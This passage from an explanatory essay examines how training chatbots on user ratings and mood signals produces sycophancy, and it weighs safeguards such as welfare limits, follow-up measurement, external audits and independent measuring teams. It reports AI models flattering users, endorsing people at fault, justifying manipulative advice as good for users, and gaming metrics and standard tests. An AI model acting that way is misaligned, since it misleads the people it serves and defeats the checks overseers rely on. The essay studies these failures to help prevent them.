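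This flattery spread because the model couldn't distinguish users who wanted it from those who didn't. When the researchers revealed users' goals during training, the model mostly flattered only the users who wanted it, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. When another model's rating of the whole conversation replaced the mood score, about three-quarters of the effect remained, possibly because the conversations showed how pleased users were.

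User feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they were later, and preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people choosing between answers only weakly preferred the more agreeable one, often when agreeing was appropriate.

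They also tested scores that sound closer to welfare. They told an AI judge to reward qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model to score well with it. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when the judge gave those qualities less weight. They had picked qualities likely to favor flattery, so the result shows only that a caring-sounding score can have this effect.

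Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in real users' ratings. Conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's words and often regretted it. A metric based on ratings would therefore miss users who never realized that anything had gone wrong.

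### Who decides what is good for users?

All these arguments assume that a chatbot people enjoy may be bad for them. Critics say a company that acts on that assumption is being paternalistic. The company doesn't know its users' lives, may not share their values, and has its own reasons to prefer caution. Someone who used GPT-4o every night could fairly say that an adult's choice of confidant is none of OpenAI's business.

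Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for a person's risks disempowering them, even if the aim is good. They also acknowledge that high ratings might reflect a genuine wish to defer. Users have grounds to distrust companies, too. Many of those whose posts appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought companies had deliberately made chatbots flatter people to keep them engaged. Appeals to welfare can also disguise harm. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative models write out their reasoning, the models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

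The objection is stronger against overruling users than against measuring how they are doing. In a life satisfaction survey, users still give their own judgment, but they give it later and about more than the last reply. A company that changes its product because users report being worse off is taking their word for it. But the company still chooses the questions, and giving sleep and friendships more weight than pleasure is a value judgment that it should make publicly.

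To answer the objection, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. It would briefly explain any pushback, and users could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. The people most attached to flattery may also never choose to be challenged. These drawbacks seem acceptable for adults, but they are harder to accept for a 14-year-old.

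Training on reactions doesn't reliably respect people's choices either. In the mood experiments, some of the people at fault explicitly asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong. Training on what other users had rewarded still raised its endorsement of them by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for people who hadn't asked.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

One proposal is to treat welfare as a limit instead of a target. The company would choose updates for their usefulness or revenue, but reject any that reduced users' welfare by more than a set amount. It would then gain nothing by raising the welfare score beyond what the limit requires. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can still improve results if the system pursuing it is sufficiently constrained, but the proof doesn't establish how much optimization is safe for a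 company's product. Meta's moderately trained version avoided the repetitive goodbyes of the heavily trained one. Han and colleagues suggested requiring a minimum helpfulness score as well, but didn't test this.

A company can also easily pass a limit by running a small study. With 100 people in each group, researchers would miss a real loss of 0.2 standard deviations about 70 percent of the time. The company should have to show that any loss is smaller than the limit, not just that it found none. The limit must also cover the total change over time, since ten updates that each lower welfare by 0.05 standard deviations add up to a loss of half a standard deviation.

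Measuring outcomes away from the platform makes manipulation harder, because a chatbot can raise someone's mood for five minutes more easily than it can get them more sleep or more evenings with friends. The experiments in which people gave up Facebook or AI assistants show that researchers can collect this data. But a company could still learn to improve survey answers without improving people's lives. Anderson and colleagues sensibly suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. No study discussed here shows what happens when a company trains a chatbot on follow-ups.

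Giving credit for successful exits would correct the bias toward Design B, and the study of teenagers on Character.AI recommends "ease of exit" as a design principle. The researchers based it on Reddit posts and haven't shown that it improves people's lives. Meta's experience suggests that a chatbot could game credit based on how conversations end. Both versions trained on "Love" reactions said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Fewer questions might suit someone who wanted a recipe, but not someone working up the courage to mention an abusive partner. Credit should depend on how people are doing weeks later, compared with similar people who had the old version.

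Outside auditors can find problems that standard tests miss. Zhang and colleagues' trained models looked normal on common tests of sycophancy and empathy, but a test that separated people who were at fault from those who weren't showed that training had changed them. Measured the same way, five of six usable models released by other developers endorsed people at fault who had asked for honesty more often than their original models did. The released models differed from their originals in several ways, so the comparison can't prove that rewarding empathy was the cause.

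Auditors also need information about how the model was trained, not just the finished model. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests often missed targeted manipulation. They found it more promising to examine the model's replies to the kinds of conversations used in training, but only the developer has those conversations. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users behind their training, since it affects how readily a chatbot agrees with everyone. An audit that covers only a model's public answers could therefore give false reassurance.

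The last proposal is to separate the people who measure welfare from those responsible for growth. Facebook had a similar arrangement in its integrity team, whose data scientists helped work out what was going wrong. In early 2020, the company stopped boosting civic and health posts for the reshares and comments they were likely to attract, after tests showed that removing the boost reduced false content. But when the team proposed extending the fix, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the measure Facebook had introduced in the name of well-being became a reason not to repair the damage.

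OpenAI's Model Behavior team also raised doubts about the HH update, but the company released it anyway. Separation helped people notice problems in both cases but didn't give them the authority to stop a launch. A measuring team probably needs that authority, along with a budget and promotions that don't depend on growth, though neither case shows whether this would be enough.
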